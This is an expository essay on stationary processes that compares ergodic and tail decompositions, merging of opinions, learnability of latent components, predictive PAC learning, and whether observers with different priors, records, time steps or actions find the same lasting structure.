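We can extend any stationary process to have an infinite past, and then it also has a *past tail*, made up of the events that we can decide from the observations before any given time, however early. For stationary processes with finitely many possible outcomes, the past and future tails are the same, up to events of probability zero. This isn't obvious from the definitions, but it follows from a theorem of Mark Pinsker's, which Kułaga-Przymus and Lemańczyk (2020) use in *Entropy rate of product of independent processes*.

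The reason involves the *entropy rate*, the average amount of information, in bits, that each new symbol adds to the ones before it. We can calculate it by dividing the entropy of a long block by the block's length. A fair coin has an entropy rate of 1. The rotation without noise has an entropy rate of 0, because a block of a thousand symbols can be only one of 2,000 strings, and 11 bits are enough to specify which one. A block has the same entropy whether we read it forwards or backwards, so a process with finitely many symbols is equally unpredictable in both directions.

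For any event A, we can record at each time whether A is true of the history as seen from that time, which gives a sequence of yeses and noes. Pinsker showed that A belongs to the past tail exactly when this sequence has entropy rate zero. Entropy rate doesn't depend on the direction of time, so the same criterion holds for the future tail, and the two tails agree.

We can see half of this directly. The information in each new symbol is what the yes/no sequence contributes plus what the symbol adds for someone who already knows that entire sequence. If A is in the past tail, the remote past already determines the sequence, so knowing it doesn't help anyone who has seen the past to predict the next symbol. The second term therefore equals the full entropy rate of the process, and the first must be zero. This subtraction requires finite entropies, which is why the number of outcomes matters.

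The events that meet this criterion form the *Pinsker sigma-field*, which *On the entropy of processes generated by quasifactors* (2025) describes as the "deterministic part" of a system. Invariant information never changes, while tail information can change as long as it does so predictably, like the phase of the alternating source.

As in the rotation example, every event meets the criterion in any stationary process with finitely many outcomes and entropy rate zero, so the tail contains the entire history. Tal (2026) recalls in *On a Constraint on Invariant Measures of Certain Cellular Automata* that the Pinsker sigma-field is the tail of any finite-valued observation from which we can reconstruct the whole system. Two such instruments would therefore leave the same information in the tail, even if they divided the circle in different places.

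### When the tails disagree

With infinitely many possible outcomes, the future and past tails can differ as much as possible. In an example from Al-Najjar and Shmaya, each observation is an infinite list containing today's flip of a fair coin and every earlier flip. Every later observation includes all the flips up to now, so the future tail contains the entire history. Early observations contain only early flips, so the past tail is trivial by Kolmogorov's zero-one law.

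Conditioning on the future tail then gives the pre-printed tape again. This time the tape is useless, because someone who has read every logbook so far still can't predict tomorrow's flip.

A single real number can serve as the logbook, so the example is less contrived than it looks. Bradley mentions that one tail can be trivial without the other in a simple *autoregressive* process, where each value is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus fresh noise. Suppose each step halves the current value and then adds 1/2 if a fair coin lands heads. In binary, this puts the newest flip in the first place after the point and moves all the older ones along by one, so an exact reading contains every flip so far. If the instrument records only a fixed number of binary digits, even a billion, old flips eventually drop off the end and the future tail is trivial. An exact reading and an extremely precise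 one therefore lead to opposite answers about what persists. Real instruments have finite precision, so the finite case seems the relevant one, but the example shows that idealizing measurements as continuous is not always harmless.

Bradley also describes a *double tail*, which contains the events we can decide from the remote past and the remote future together. B. M. Gurevich constructed a stationary process with finitely many symbols in which the past and future tails are both trivial but the double tail contains the whole history. We can erase a middle stretch of any length, and the two ends together will determine what was there. Either end alone gives less information about any particular symbol the further away it is, and none in the limit. The double tail doesn't help with forecasting, since the agent hasn't seen the far future. It matters more for reconstructing a gap in a record,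 and for spatial systems, where the remote region extends in every direction.

### Two meanings of "persistent"

None of these differences appear for exchangeable sequences. Such a sequence can't contain a clock, because reordering the observations doesn't change their joint distribution. Del Vecchio and Rossi (2026), in *A Dynamical Approach to Non-Commutative de Finetti Theory*, attribute to Richard Olshen the theorem that an exchangeable sequence has the same invariant and tail sigma-fields, up to events of probability zero. By de Finetti's theorem, the observations are independent once we condition on the invariant information. By Kolmogorov's law, the invariant information then determines every tail event, so the tail sigma-field contains nothing more.

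The symmetric events, which are unchanged by finite reorderings, also give the same information. *de Finetti's theorem and the existence of regular conditional distributions* (Potaptchik, Roy and Schrittesser, 2023) shows that the running average converges to the expected value conditional on any of the three. We therefore can't use the coin example that motivated the proposal to choose among them.

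For other processes we have to choose, and the invariant sigma-field is the right one for long-run frequencies, such as how often it rains or how often rain follows rain. Its components are stationary, so they describe the process equally well whenever the observer arrives. The invariant sigma-field also gives the same information in both directions of time, however many possible outcomes there are.

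The tail sigma-field is the right choice for forecasts about a particular time in the distant future. It applies to processes that aren't stationary, and its components capture every lasting advantage that early data could provide. The original argument for the proposal, that an agent shouldn't throw away information that would improve its forecasts forever, supports using the tail. Al-Najjar and Shmaya show that an observer can learn the tail decomposition of a stationary process with finitely many outcomes in the same weak sense as the ergodic one. However, the tail's latent variable may be as detailed as the history itself, and it can vanish if the clock is even slightly irregular.

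## Which decomposition can an observer learn?

The invariant and tail decompositions both describe a process as it looks to someone with an infinite record, but any observer's record is finite. After n observations, an observer forecasts with μ(· | x₁…xₙ), the law of the process given the record so far. Someone who also knows the component forecasts with μ_θ(· | x₁…xₙ). The observer learns the decomposition if these two forecasts converge as n grows. Whether they do depends on how far ahead the forecasts must reach, and on whether we require agreement at all late times or only at most of them.

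### Merging of opinions

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the basic theorem in 1962. Suppose an observer forecasts with a law P while the observations follow a law Q. After n observations, the largest disagreement between the two laws is

dₙ = sup |P(A | x₁…xₙ) − Q(A | x₁…xₙ)|,

where A ranges over all events, including those about the infinite future. The theorem requires Q to be *absolutely continuous* with respect to P, which means that every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. Then dₙ → 0 for almost every history that Q produces, and we say that P *merges* with Q.

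The proof in QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* uses the likelihood ratio Q(x₁…xₙ)/P(x₁…xₙ). Absolute continuity makes this ratio converge to a positive, finite limit. Once the ratio is close to its limit, later observations barely change it, so both laws must give nearly the same probabilities to the whole future.

Suppose the machine that is a two-state Markov chain with probability 0.4 and a fair coin with probability 0.6 is in fact the chain. The chain's distribution is absolutely continuous with respect to the machine's, because it has weight 0.4 in that mixture. The observer's forecast is a weighted average of the chain's and the coin's. The chain's forecast gives probability 1 to the long-run frequency of 1s being 0.25, and the coin's gives it probability 0. So dₙ is exactly the probability the observer still gives to the coin, which is typically below one in a billion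 after a hundred symbols. The theorem applies in the same way to any decomposition into countably many components with positive weights.

The observer's total error over time is also bounded. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures the expected extra loss, in bits, from forecasting the next symbol with P when its true distribution is Q. The machine gives every string at least 0.4 times the probability that the chain gives it, so the expected extra loss, summed over all time, is at most log₂(1/0.4), or about 1.3 bits.

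In *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures*, Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025) use such sums to identify the individual histories on which merging happens. They consider computable laws that give every finite string of 0s and 1s a positive probability. A history is *Martin-Löf random* under Q if it passes every computable test of a certain kind for being typical of Q. They prove that these are exactly the histories along which the sum is finite for every P whose expected sum is finite. So "almost every history" here means every history that is Martin-Löf random under Q, whatever P is.

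This kind of merging fails for the coin of unknown bias. Suppose θ is 0.8. Someone who knows this is certain that the long-run frequency of heads will be 0.8, while the observer gives that exact value probability zero and will still do so after any number of flips, so dₙ = 1 for every n. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for this kind of merging.

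Yet the observer's forecast of the next flip approaches 0.8. The total excess loss grows without limit, reaching about 9 bits after a million flips, but the excess loss per flip shrinks to zero. Kalai and Lehrer (1994) and Lehrer and Smorodinsky, in *Compatible Measures and Merging* (1996), therefore studied weaker kinds of merging that compare only forecasts of the near future. Al-Najjar and Shmaya note that these weaker kinds are usually enough for people who discount the future or care only about a fixed number of periods.

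### Neither too fine nor too coarse

The 1997 working paper version of *Bayesian Representation of Stochastic Processes under Learning* (Jackson, Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1999) gives exact definitions of the two requirements from the coin example.

A decomposition is *learnable* if, for almost every component and almost every history it produces, the observer's forecasts approach those of someone who knows the component. These forecasts are about any fixed number of consecutive observations, at any distance in the future. Requiring learnability rules out decompositions that are too fine.

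A decomposition is *sufficient for prediction* if, within almost every component, the first t observations eventually stop affecting forecasts of the distant future. The working paper called this property "providing patterns", and we have been calling it mixing. Requiring it rules out decompositions that are too coarse. The definition concerns only the distant future because even someone who knows a Markov chain's transition probabilities needs its current state to forecast the next one.

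Some processes have no decomposition that satisfies both requirements, so Jackson and colleagues assume that the process is *asymptotically mixing*. This means that for any δ > 0 and any string length, once the record is long enough, learning the next observation changes the probability of any such string in the remote future by a proportion smaller than δ. The coin of unknown bias meets this condition. If the first flip is heads, the probability of heads on any distant flip rises from 1/2 to 2/3. After 100 flips with 80 heads, another head only raises it from 0.794 to 0.796. The condition therefore allows early events to have large permanent effects, but limits late events to small ones. Mixtures of Markov chains are asymptotically mixing, and so is the play of a repeated game if finite automata choose the players' moves.

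By the theorem, any asymptotically mixing process has a decomposition that is learnable and sufficient for prediction, and conditioning on the tail sigma-field gives one. Any other decomposition with both properties is *asymptotically equivalent* to it, which means roughly that the two put the same weight on components with the same long-range forecasts.

A fair coin, for example, has a decomposition in which the first flip has a bias of either 2/3 or 1/3, with equal probability, and all later flips are fair. This decomposition is equivalent to leaving the coin's law undivided.

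To see why the tail decomposition is learnable, suppose we forecast the next observation using both the record so far and everything after some distant time. As that time moves further away, the extra information shrinks to the tail, so the forecast approaches that of someone who knows the tail component. But asymptotic mixing implies that, given a long record, the next observation is nearly independent of the distant future, so the observer can forecast nearly as well without the extra information. The tail decomposition is also sufficient for prediction, since its components are mixing.

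To show uniqueness, suppose two decompositions have both properties. A single history belongs to one component of each. Because both decompositions are learnable, the observer's long-range forecasts come close to those of both components as the history unfolds. Neither component's long-range forecasts depend on the early record, so the two components must give the same forecasts for the distant future.

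The proof that the tail decomposition is learnable covers only forecasts of the next observation, but the uniqueness proof requires forecasts at every distance. The working paper connects the two proofs with a lemma that is false in general, because the forecasts of two laws can converge to each other for the next observation without doing so for distant ones.

An imaginary country holds an endless series of elections, each followed by a long term of office. An observer sees individual votes during an election and monthly economic news during a term. In each election, one of two parties is slightly more likely than the other to get each vote. This advantage shrinks from one election to the next, but the electorates grow fast enough that the party with the advantage almost always wins. The news is good 90% of the time under one party and 10% of the time under the other.

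An insider who knows every lean is hardly better than the observer at predicting the next vote, and during a term they both know who won. But before each election, the insider knows who will almost certainly govern, while the observer gives each party a probability of 1/2. If the leans are independent, the undivided law and the insider's decomposition are both sufficient for prediction and learnable one observation at a time, but they aren't equivalent. Uniqueness therefore needs the stronger definition of learnable, and the working paper proves only that the tail is learnable in the weaker sense. The difference doesn't matter for the machine or the coin of unknown bias, where forecasts of the distant future converge too.

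A decomposition can also be equivalent to the tail without being learnable. In another of Jackson and colleagues' examples, a fair coin is flipped repeatedly, and the component specifies, for each n, whether the flip just before time (n+1)ⁿ⁺¹ will match the flip at time nⁿ. Any window of fixed length that starts late enough contains at most one flip from each pair, so knowing the component doesn't affect forecasts of such windows made far in advance. But just before the second flip of each pair, someone who knows the component can predict it with certainty, while the observer can't.

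### What goes wrong without mixing

Jackson and colleagues use a process that keeps introducing new coins, each with its own unknown bias, to show why they need a condition. Coin 1 produces flips 1, 4, 27, 256 and so on. Coin 2 takes the 1st, 4th, 27th, 256th and so on of the remaining places, and each later coin does the same with the places still left. The first flips of the first five coins come at times 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7.

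Every coin returns infinitely often, so its early flips always help predict some later ones. A decomposition sufficient for prediction must therefore include all the biases. But there is always a coin the observer has never seen, and someone who knows the biases can predict its first flip better than the observer can. So no decomposition can be both learnable and sufficient for prediction.

That process isn't stationary, but the same problem can arise in stationary processes. In an example that Al-Najjar and Shmaya adapted from work by Boris Ryabko, war breaks out in each period with probability 1/2. In peacetime the economy is either good or bad, depending only on the number of peaceful periods since the last war. The observer doesn't know which numbers go with a good economy and initially treats each one as a fair coin flip. The ergodic component is the complete list, such as "good after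 one period of peace, bad after two, bad after three".

The observer learns the list from experience, but doesn't yet know the next entry whenever peace lasts longer than ever before. The observer then gives war a probability of 1/2 and each economic outcome 1/4, while someone who knows the list gives 1/2 to war, 1/2 to the correct economic outcome and 0 to the other. There will always be another record-long peace, so their probabilities will keep differing and the decomposition isn't learnable. The tail decomposition is the same as the ergodic one here, so it isn't learnable either.

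But the disagreements become rare. Each new record takes about twice as long as the one before, so we should expect about 19 in the first million periods and about 29 in the first billion.

### Learning at almost all times

An observer's error at each time is the difference between their forecast of the next observation and the forecast of someone who knows the component. A decomposition is *weakly learnable* if the observer's average error over time goes to zero. Equivalently, the errors themselves go to zero outside a set of times that makes up a vanishing fraction of the total. Al-Najjar and Shmaya prove that the ergodic decomposition of every stationary process is weakly learnable.

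Someone who knows the component can compute the exact probability of the next observation by dividing the probability of a string of n + 1 observations by the probability of its first n. An observer who doesn't know the component can't estimate these two probabilities from frequencies, because they have seen the shorter string only once and the longer one never. If the process is exchangeable, the observer can instead count outcomes and ignore their order. *Exchangeable Processes* shows that exchangeable processes are the only stationary ones for which these counts are enough.

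The proof gives the process an infinite past and compares the observer, who started at time 0, with someone who has been watching forever. Let gₙ be the difference between a forecast based on the last n observations and one based on the entire past. With the present moment fixed, gₙ → 0 for almost every history, because a longer record includes more of the past.

At time n, the observer has exactly the last n observations, and the error is gₙ for the history as seen from time n. The present moment changes as n grows, so the error need not go to zero. The observer may keep reaching moments when n observations aren't enough, such as when a period of peace becomes the longest so far. But Maker's extension of Birkhoff's theorem shows that the average of these errors over time goes to zero.

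Someone who has been watching forever also knows the component, because they can calculate the block frequencies from the past. By the same argument, an observer who knows the component and one who doesn't both make nearly the same forecasts as the person with the infinite past at almost all times, so their forecasts also nearly match each other.

Suppose an agent chooses among finitely many actions in each period and receives a payoff between 0 and 1. If the decomposition is weakly learnable and the agent acts optimally given its beliefs, then over a long enough horizon its expected average payoff is almost as high as it would be if it knew the component. This is less reassuring when a single period can matter a great deal. In the war example, the errors occur only in unprecedented circumstances, and a long-run average gives those periods almost no weight.

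### The finest decomposition that passes

The same proof works for the tail decomposition when there are finitely many possible outcomes. The infinite past contains the past tail, and the past and future tails agree, so an observer who has seen the infinite past also knows the tail component. Al-Najjar and Shmaya conclude that the ergodic decomposition does not capture everything an observer can learn about a stationary process. For example, it does not capture the starting phase of the alternating source.

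Without further restrictions, an observer can learn something finer than the tail. Suppose the component of a fair coin specifies the results of flips 1, 4, 27, 256 and so on, and nothing else. Knowing the component is a great advantage on those flips, but they are so rare that the average advantage goes to zero. This decomposition and the undivided law are both weakly learnable and sufficient for prediction, yet they aren't even asymptotically equivalent. Uniqueness therefore fails if we replace "learnable" with "weakly learnable" in the theorem of Jackson and colleagues.

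These components depend on special dates, which seems out of place in a description of a stationary process. We can exclude them by conditioning only on *shift-invariant* sigma-fields. A sigma-field is shift-invariant if shifting time maps its collection of events onto itself, even if individual events change. The tail sigma-field of the alternating source qualifies because a shift only swaps "starts high" and "starts low".

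With this restriction, the tail decomposition is the finest that an observer can weakly learn. Suppose that conditioning on some shift-invariant sigma-field gives a weakly learnable decomposition. By the argument above, someone who knows the infinite past can't forecast the next observation any better by learning the answers to the sigma-field's questions. Applying this to each future observation in turn, we find that the answers can't improve a forecast of any part of the future.

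The past and future together determine all the answers. If the answers give no further information about the future once we know the past, the past alone must determine them. The questions are the same from every starting time, so the past up to any earlier time must also determine the answers. The answers therefore belong to the past tail, which is the same as the future tail.

The tail decomposition therefore has a stronger claim than the ergodic one to describe everything lasting that an observer can learn. But Al-Najjar and Shmaya's theorem about the tail requires finitely many outcomes, as the logbook of coin flips shows, while their theorem about the ergodic decomposition extends to infinitely many. Both theorems also extend to a stationary process conditioned on an event of positive probability, such as the event that a finite-state Markov chain starts in a particular state.

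### Predicting without identifying

These definitions concern what the observer can forecast. Statisticians more often ask whether a Bayesian method is *consistent*, meaning that the observer's beliefs about the hidden variable converge on its true value. Joseph Doob proved that they converge whenever the complete history determines that value. Both the ergodic component and the fair coin's pre-printed tape meet this condition, although the tape is useless for forecasting.

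An observer can also forecast perfectly without ever identifying the component. One example is the coin that is fair except on its first flip, when its bias toward heads is either 2/3 or 1/3. If that flip lands heads, the observer assigns probability 2/3 to the bias having been 2/3 and never revises this, because later flips don't depend on the first flip's bias. For the same reason, the uncertainty doesn't make the observer's forecasts of later flips any worse.

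| Process and hidden variable | Do beliefs converge on the true value? | Do forecasts converge? |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin, whole sequence | Yes | No |
| Coin of unknown bias, bias | Yes | Yes |
| Fair coin, bias of the first flip only | No | Yes |
| War and economy, complete list | Yes | At almost all times |

Jackson and colleagues suggest requiring a decomposition to be consistent, as well as learnable and sufficient for prediction. This would remove redundant distinctions, such as two labels for the same component. For an agent, the forecasts seem more important, since an extra label does little harm. But if we want to find the hidden variable inside a model, redundancy is a problem, because two equally good forecasters could divide the same component in different ways.

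### What a learner should aim at

Machine learning theory uses another standard, *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, which starts with a class of functions, such as the losses of different prediction rules. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average of every function over the data should be within ε of its expected value. The number of observations this requires is the *sample complexity*. If it is small, a rule that did well on even a small amount of past data should also do well in future.

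The expected value is unambiguous for independent draws from one distribution, but not for the machine, because no single run has the overall average of 0.4 as its long-run fraction of 1s. Some earlier work used the expected value of the next observation given the record, but for the chain this value keeps changing because it depends on the latest symbol.

Shalizi and Kontorovich (2013), in *Predictive PAC Learning and Process Decompositions*, propose that a learner target the expected value conditional on the invariant sigma-field, which is 0.25 for the chain and 0.5 for the coin. They argue that a learner should care about the future of the run that supplied its data rather than an average over other systems it will never encounter. In 1956, Norbert Wiener used the ergodic decomposition similarly to argue that weather forecasters do not need a full dynamical model of the atmosphere.

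With this target, mixing components together doesn't increase the number of observations needed. If n observations are enough to keep every component's probability of failure at or below δ, they are also enough for the mixture, because its probability of failure is a weighted average of the components' probabilities.

The reduction in sample size can be large. Vladimir Pestov used the moving target to extend PAC learning from independent to exchangeable observations, and his bound required half the error and a failure probability of δε instead of δ. For estimating the frequency of a single event with ε = δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality for independent draws gives a sample size of 738, and Pestov's stricter requirements raise it to 5,348.

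Conditioning on the component also removes a misleading kind of dependence. One standard measure of dependence asks how much knowing the infinite past changes the probabilities of events in the distant future, taking the largest change for each past and averaging over pasts. For a mixture of components that are themselves mixing in this strong sense, with weights π₁, π₂, …, this measure falls to

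π₁(1 − π₁) + π₂(1 − π₂) + …

and no further. For the machine, that is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. For the coin of unknown bias, the measure is 1 at every distance, the highest possible value, even though the flips are independent once we know the bias. Results that require dependence to die out don't apply to either mixture as a whole, but they do apply within each component.

Shalizi and Kontorovich need a single sample size n that works for all the components. Ergodic processes can converge arbitrarily slowly, so this requires an extra assumption, such as a common bound on how long dependence lasts.

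This result supports treating the component as the right target, but it gives less support to the claim that an agent should model the component, because the learner only has to choose the rule with the lowest average loss so far. It doesn't need a list of possible components or a belief about which one it is in.

This standard also favours the invariant sigma-field over the tail sigma-field, because the learner's target is a long-run average. The starting phase of the alternating source, for example, does not affect that average.

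## Do different observers get the same structure?

Two observers of the same process can start with different beliefs, record different things, use different time steps or act differently. We can find out which of these differences affect the structure by varying them one at a time.

### Changing the prior

Observers with different stationary priors may disagree about how probable each ergodic component is, but they assign almost every history to the same component, because the history's block frequencies don't depend on their beliefs. This also holds for the tail components of a stationary process, because we can first find the ergodic component and then condition that single law on its tail.

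The observers don't need to be Bayesians. In de Finetti's theorem, exchangeable beliefs determine both the possible biases and the weights on them. De Castro and Al-Najjar's version of the ergodic theorem starts from people's preferences between bets instead of a prior. These people ignore the order of the outcomes when they choose, but they may be unable to compare some bets, or may choose in ways that no single probability law explains.

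However, an observer who gives the true component a weight of zero can't learn it by Bayesian updating. Suppose an observer is certain that the machine from the earlier sections contains either the fair coin or the two-state Markov chain, but it contains a coin that prints a 1 with probability 0.7. Counting would reveal the 0.7, but Bayes' rule can only move weight between the two candidates. Each symbol favours the fair coin over the chain by 0.33 bits on average, so after 100 symbols the odds on the fair coin have typically grown more than a millionfold. The observer becomes almost certain that the coin is fair, even though 70% of the symbols are 1s, and continues to lose 0.12 bits per symbol compared with someone who knows the true source.

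So the map from histories to components is common to all stationary observers, but each observer has their own list of components to consider.

### Changing what we record

Suppose an observer of a coin records only whether each flip agrees with the one before. If the coin lands heads with probability 0.3, two flips are both heads with probability 0.09 and both tails with probability 0.49, so they agree with probability 0.58. A coin that lands heads with probability 0.7 gives the same total. Longer records don't distinguish the coins either, because swapping heads and tails throughout turns one coin into the other and preserves every agreement. The two coins, which someone watching the flips could tell apart, therefore merge into one component for this observer.

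An observer who has the record of agreements needs only the first flip to reconstruct all the others. Without that bit, the observer cannot distinguish a coin with bias θ from one with bias 1 − θ.

If an observer computes a coarser record from the history by the same rule at every time, the record can merge ergodic components but cannot split them. Dropping the first symbol of the history then drops the first entry of the record, so any invariant event about the record is also an invariant event about the history. Such an event has probability 0 or 1 within each ergodic component of the history, so the record of that component is also ergodic.

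Two observers have matching components if each can compute the other's record from their own by a fixed rule. For example, someone who writes down single coin flips and someone who writes down overlapping pairs of flips will agree about the structure.

The rule has to be the same at every time. The alternating source, which prints mostly 1s in its high phase and mostly 0s in its low phase, has one ergodic component. An observer who writes down only every second symbol has less information, but their record has two components, because entries two steps apart always come from the same phase. Depending on the starting phase, this observer sees 1s either 90% or 10% of the time.

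An instrument can also add structure. Suppose a thermometer permanently reads either two degrees too high or two degrees too low, and we don't know which. Its readings have two components even if the weather has only one. An agent that modeled the readings correctly would have a latent variable that describes the thermometer, not the weather.

### Changing the step of time

A timer switches a lamp between on and off every twelve hours. Somebody who first visits at a random time and then returns every twelve hours sees the lamp alternate, and this two-step cycle has one ergodic component. Somebody who instead returns once a day finds the lamp either always on or always off, so the process they observe has two components. The second observer's shift is the first observer's shift applied twice, and an event can be unchanged by two steps without being unchanged by one.

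Doubling the step splits an ergodic component into at most two parts and doesn't split a mixing component. The coin and the chain inside the machine are mixing, so they remain the same two components if we look at every second symbol, or every hundredth. Only sources with a regular cycle can split.

We can also replace the shift with other transformations, such as reordering finitely many of the lamp's readings. This leaves all the later readings in place, so the starting phase is invariant under finite reorderings, though not under the shift.

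When records have no natural order in time, the structure depends even more on the choice of transformations. Pęski (2008), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Invariant Distributions*, considers a company that wants to predict who will buy its product. If the company knows nothing that distinguishes one customer from another, its beliefs should not change when we permute the customers. By de Finetti's theorem, the purchases can then be correlated only through a common factor, such as how appealing the product is.

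Now suppose the company sells many products. If other customers bought a product, it is probably good, but if the same customer bought a different product, that may only show that the customer isn't picky. The company therefore can't treat all customer-product pairs as interchangeable, but it can still treat customers as interchangeable with each other, and products likewise. Under this smaller group of permutations, each customer has a hidden variable, and so does each product. The company can learn these variables because each one affects infinitely many possible purchases.

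Pęski calls a set of observations a *concept* if only finitely many of its images under the permitted permutations contain any given observation. All the purchases by one customer form a concept, because renaming turns this set into another customer's purchases, and each purchase belongs to only one customer. But if the company sells one product and can't distinguish its customers, a pair of customers isn't a concept, since each customer belongs to infinitely many pairs. If every pair had its own independent hidden variable, infinitely many of these variables would affect each customer in the same way, which is possible only if none has any effect. Pęski shows that, under some conditions on the group of permutations, we can build every invariant law from independent variables attached to the concepts.

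If the company also knows its customers' zip codes and which firm makes each product, zip codes and firms become concepts too, as do combinations such as one customer's dealings with one firm. So the company's concepts depend on what it treats as interchangeable, which it has to decide before it sees any purchases.

Only some of these learnable variables are invariant. Renaming the customers reorders their tastes and leaves only the common factor fixed. A particular customer's taste resembles the phase of the alternating source, which persists even though the shift changes it.

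### Changing the actions

Charvin's doctoral thesis, *Structure and Information Parsimony* (2026), extends the ergodic decomposition from the passive observers considered so far to agents whose actions affect what they see. It uses a *Markov decision process*, in which the probabilities of the environment's next state depend on its current state and the agent's action. The agent's *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state.

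This version has no rewards and the policy is fixed, so averaging over the agent's actions gives an ordinary Markov chain. Each starting state leads to an ergodic law, which gives the long-run fraction of time the chain spends in each part of the environment. Two states belong to the same component if they lead to the same ergodic law. Charvin suggests that these components could be the classes an agent perceives, such as an object's shape, which stays the same however the agent turns the object.

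A die lying squarely on a table can have 24 orientations. One agent only spins it flat on the table, by zero, one, two or three quarter turns with equal probability. The top face never changes, so the orientations form six components of four orientations each. Another agent chooses among all 24 rotations with equal probability and can bring any face to the top, so there is only one component. The number on top is lasting structure for the first agent and a temporary state for the second.

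Both results are cases of a theorem in the thesis. If the actions form a group and the policy chooses evenly among them in every state, the components are the *orbits*, where an orbit is the set of all states that the actions can reach from a given state. Without such a policy, orbits and components can differ. For example, the irrational rotation of a circle has a single ergodic component but uncountably many orbits, and Charvin argues that it makes more sense to treat the circle as one class.

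A group contains only actions that the agent can undo. Suppose instead that a robot can break a vase but cannot repair it. If the robot never knocks the vase over, an intact vase stays intact and a broken one stays broken, so there are two components. If it knocks the vase over once every thousand steps on average, both starting states lead to the same long-run law, under which the vase is always broken, so there is only one component, which includes the state with the intact vase.

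The careful robot's components give it a poor model of its options. Charvin proves that we can restrict the decision process to each component so that the original process, if it starts from a stationary distribution, is a mixture of the restricted ones. But a restricted process has to stay inside its component whatever the agent does, which can require changing the consequences of actions that the policy never takes. In the component where the vase is intact, for example, knocking it over has to leave it intact. The robot's forecasts are perfect while it stays careful, but they would mislead it if it used them to decide whether to be careful.

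The decomposition depends on the agent's policy, which Charvin sees as a limitation for some purposes and an advantage for others. A decomposition that held for every policy would be useful, but one that depends on what the agent does may capture the structure that matters to its behaviour. On this account, agents partly create their environments' structure. The framework assumes that the agent observes the complete state, and Charvin has not yet applied it to a concrete agent.

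I think the limitation is the more serious of the two for a proposal about what an agent should model, because one of the main reasons to have a model is to compare policies the agent hasn't tried.

### Is the component a chance or a belief?

De Finetti thought that a coin's bias only reflects a symmetry in our beliefs about the flips, though it looks like a fact about the coin. Richard Jeffrey and Brian Skyrms defended versions of this view, in which chance is *objectified credence* (a credence is a degree of belief). *Chance is in the Map, not the Territory* defends the same view, relying mainly on Skyrms. According to the essay, we can keep everything useful about reasoning with chances while dropping some dubious metaphysics.

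Schwarz explains the attraction of this view with a story about God, who creates a world by turning a dial to set a coin's chance of heads and then choosing how each flip lands. Every sequence of flips is compatible with every setting other than 0 or 1, so it is hard to see why the flips should be evidence about the dial. De Finetti doesn't need a dial, because the usual rule for inferring chances from outcomes follows mathematically from treating the order of the flips as irrelevant.

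But Schwarz, in *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?*, doubts that we should treat the order as irrelevant. If the first twenty flips are HTHTHTHTHTHTHTHTHTHT, another H seems likely. After THHTHTHHTTTHHTTHTHHT, which also has ten heads, heads and tails seem equally likely. Exchangeability requires the same forecast in both cases. Schwarz thinks a rational person would also take deterministic patterns and Markov chains seriously, and that the resulting mixture of beliefs would have none of the usual symmetries, not even stationarity.

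The example counts against exchangeability, but a stationary prior can handle it. One such prior gives probability 0.01 to strict alternation, equally likely to begin with H or T, and 0.99 to a coin of unknown bias. After those twenty alternating flips, the odds are about 20,000 to 1 in favour of strict alternation.

A stationary prior can't give positive probability to a pattern that never repeats, such as heads on exactly the prime-numbered flips. Primes become rarer as numbers grow, so this sequence has the same block frequencies as an endless run of tails. The tail sigma-field still distinguishes the two, because the flips after any given time determine whether the sequence eventually follows the pattern. Schwarz's objection therefore damages the invariant version of the proposal more than the tail version.

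Schwarz suggests that de Finetti's followers could set aside a finite list of deterministic patterns. Given that the sequence isn't on the list, a rational person's beliefs might again be a mixture of coins. In *De Finetti's Gambit*, Schwarz offers a different defence, based on limited memory. Fifty flips have about 1.1 quadrillion possible outcomes, too many for an agent to store a probability for each. An agent who treats the flips as coming from a coin of unknown bias can store two numbers instead and add 1 to one of them after each flip.

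Schwarz conjectures that our brains do something similar. Chances would then be part of our model of the world but not part of the world. An ideal reasoner might have no such symmetries. Solomonoff's universal prior, which some people consider ideal, almost never gives two sequences of the same length the same probability, but no computer can calculate it. If Schwarz is right, observers might agree about structure because they have similar limitations, and an agent that stored its beliefs differently might disagree.

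The best realist reply is that some symmetries fit the world and others don't. Schwarz imagines two scientists who have seen the same data but whose beliefs have very different symmetries. One thinks the half-life of radium-227 is 42 seconds, and the other thinks it is 42 years. Schwarz proposes calling the second scientist's starting beliefs irrational. A realist can instead say they are wrong about radium, since less than 1% of a sample is left after five minutes. Similarly, the observer who ruled out the machine's true source has coherent beliefs but predicts worse, forever, than someone who counts the 1s.

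This reply shows that beliefs have to be judged against something outside them. But in these cases that standard is a frequency, which isn't the same as a chance. As Schwarz points out, if they were the same, it would be logically impossible to toss a fair coin an odd number of times.

The component also cannot be independent of every possible belief. For an observer who is certain of the entire sequence before the first flip, the component is the sequence itself. A map that suited every such observer would make each sequence its own component, as with the pre-printed tape. Observers can therefore share a map only if we exclude some of them, which we do by requiring stationarity.

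The proposal requires agents to agree about hidden structure. Stationary observers with the same record and the same time step do agree, whether they regard a coin's bias as a property of the coin or as a summary of their own beliefs, so the proposal can leave open whether chances exist.

### Could physics fix the choice?

The component of a history is therefore objective only relative to a choice of observables and dynamics. The observables are what the observer records at each step, and the dynamics are the transformation from one step to the next, including the policy of any agent involved. Once we fix both, the prior affects only the weights. We could call the structure objective without qualification only if something other than the observer made these choices.

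Physics can narrow the choice of dynamics. We can require an event to be unchanged by the passage of any amount of time, instead of choosing a step of twelve hours or a day. The lamp then has one component. An observer whose visits are an irrational fraction of a day apart also finds one component, because the visits eventually sample the whole cycle evenly.

We can also treat the agent as part of the physical system, which makes its policy part of the dynamics. But then the room with the careful robot and the room with the clumsy one are different systems with different ergodic components. Physics would fix the structure for each combination of agent and environment, and two agents in identical rooms could still disagree about what lasts.

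The least arbitrary choice of observables is the complete physical state. In an isolated gas that follows deterministic, reversible laws, any later state determines all the earlier ones, so the tail sigma-field contains the whole history. The invariant sigma-field contains only what the motion conserves, such as total energy. This supports using the invariant sigma-field for physical systems and fits Wentworth's argument that very different minds would track the same few properties of a gas.

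No instrument records the complete state. But if each observer's record is a fixed function of the same physical state, with the same dynamics, then the rule about coarser records implies that each observer's components are the physical components, with some possibly merged. Observers may miss distinctions that others make, but none of them can find a lasting distinction that isn't already in the physical system.

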